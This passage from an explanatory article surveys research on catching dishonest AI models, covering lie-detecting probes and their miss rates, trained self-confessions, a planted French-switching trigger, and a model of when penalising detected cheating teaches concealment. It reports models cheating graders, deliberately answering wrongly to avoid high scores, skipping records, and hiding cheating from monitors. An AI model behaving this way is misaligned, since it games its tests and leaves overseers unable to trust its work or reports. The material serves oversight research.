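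The choice of training examples seems to explain part of the problem. If the model always says what it takes to be true in those examples, a probe may learn to detect what the model is about to say, and this fails when the model lies. In the paper's own experiments, probes trained only on honest examples scored near zero in some cases of deception. Probes trained on a mix of honest and deceptive examples scored 1.000, so the information was still there.

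A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most cases when false alarms have to be rare. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting falsified work. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2 percent of ordinary turns, it caught 56.8 percent of the runs that contained falsification. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent, it caught 18.9 percent. Even the looser threshold would produce about 20 false alarms over a thousand ordinary turns, and someone would have to investigate each one.

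### A separate report rewarded only for honesty

OpenAI researchers have tried to train models to be honest even when they have misbehaved. After a model finishes a task, it writes a second report, called a confession, that lists what a good answer should have achieved, whether the model achieved it, and any uncertainties and judgment calls. Training rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting to a bad answer doesn't reduce the reward for that answer.

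A human employer could hardly promise an analyst that admitting to a slanted judgment won't count against them, because the boss can't forget the admission. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the arrangement for AI models to an anonymous tip line on which a model can report itself and still keep what it gained.

They argue that telling the truth is usually the easiest way to earn the second reward. Suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50 percent chance of fooling the task's grader. Cheating then earns more on the task. If a lie in the confession would also fool the confession's grader half the time, an honest confession earns more whenever that grader accepts it more than half the time. The grader should accept it that often, because the model can point to exactly how it cheated.

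One experiment deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting. The model had to write sentences with particular numbers of words, and it learned to label a sentence "(12)" when it did not have 12 words. As training went on, the grader got worse at detecting these failures in the answers. The same grader scored the model's confessions, yet their accuracy kept rising, to nearly 100 percent.

In the January 2026 follow-up, Barak and colleagues tested a newer version on kinds of misbehavior that the confession training had not covered. When a model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to say that it had failed an objective as a result. One exception was a test in which models deliberately gave wrong answers to avoid a high score. After training, they more often admitted the wrong answers without giving the motive.

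In many tests, a monitor did worse with confessions than with the written chain of thought, though confessions helped in some cases. Many of the tests asked whether a hint or bias had influenced an answer, which is not quite what confessions are designed to report. Confessions also work for models that write no reasoning.

Two later studies developed related methods. *Split Personality Training* (2026) puts the honest reporter in an add-on that is switched off during the main task, so training the reporter can't change how the model does that task. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) gave a model a hidden habit of switching to French when it saw a trigger. The rate at which the model reported the habit stayed near zero until it had learned the habit, then rose above 50 percent. This suggests the reports reflected something inside the model, because reports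 that only repeated the training examples should have appeared earlier.

The hospital's agent could confess that it had skipped 3,000 records. It would be less likely to confess that its timing tests were unrealistic if it had never recognized the problem. Barak and colleagues found that models confessed less often when they were confused than when they had misbehaved intentionally.

### When training targets the check

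Using a check to punish bad behavior can also teach a model to hide it. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, gives a simple model of when this happens. If successful cheating earns v and a detected cheat loses that reward with probability p, concealment pays when

vp(d₀ − dₖ) > c.

Here d₀ is the chance of detecting open cheating, dₖ is the chance of detecting concealed cheating, and c is the cost of concealment.

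Suppose cheating earns 10 points and concealing it costs 2. A monitor catches 80 percent of open cheating and 20 percent of concealed cheating. Leaving aside costs that are the same either way, the average rewards are:

| Rule | Open cheating | Concealed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 10 | 8 |
| Cheats lose the reward if caught | 2 | 6 |

The penalty shifts training from favoring cheating that the monitor will probably see to favoring concealed cheating, so the monitor reports fewer problems even if the model cheats as often as before. In Hochberg's model, removing the reward for cheating works better, because neither visible nor concealed cheating is then rewarded. Rewarding honest reports isn't enough to stop cheating if the cheating is still rewarded. Confessions, which Barak and colleagues describe as a way to report misbehavior after the fact, have the same limit.

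Xiao and colleagues similarly advise against training a model directly on the reasoning that testers use as evidence, because the model may learn to obscure that reasoning. Role-reversed questions could also become less reliable as evidence if a developer trained a model until it gave matching answers. The hospital should ask which checks the developer used in training, and give more weight to those it did not.
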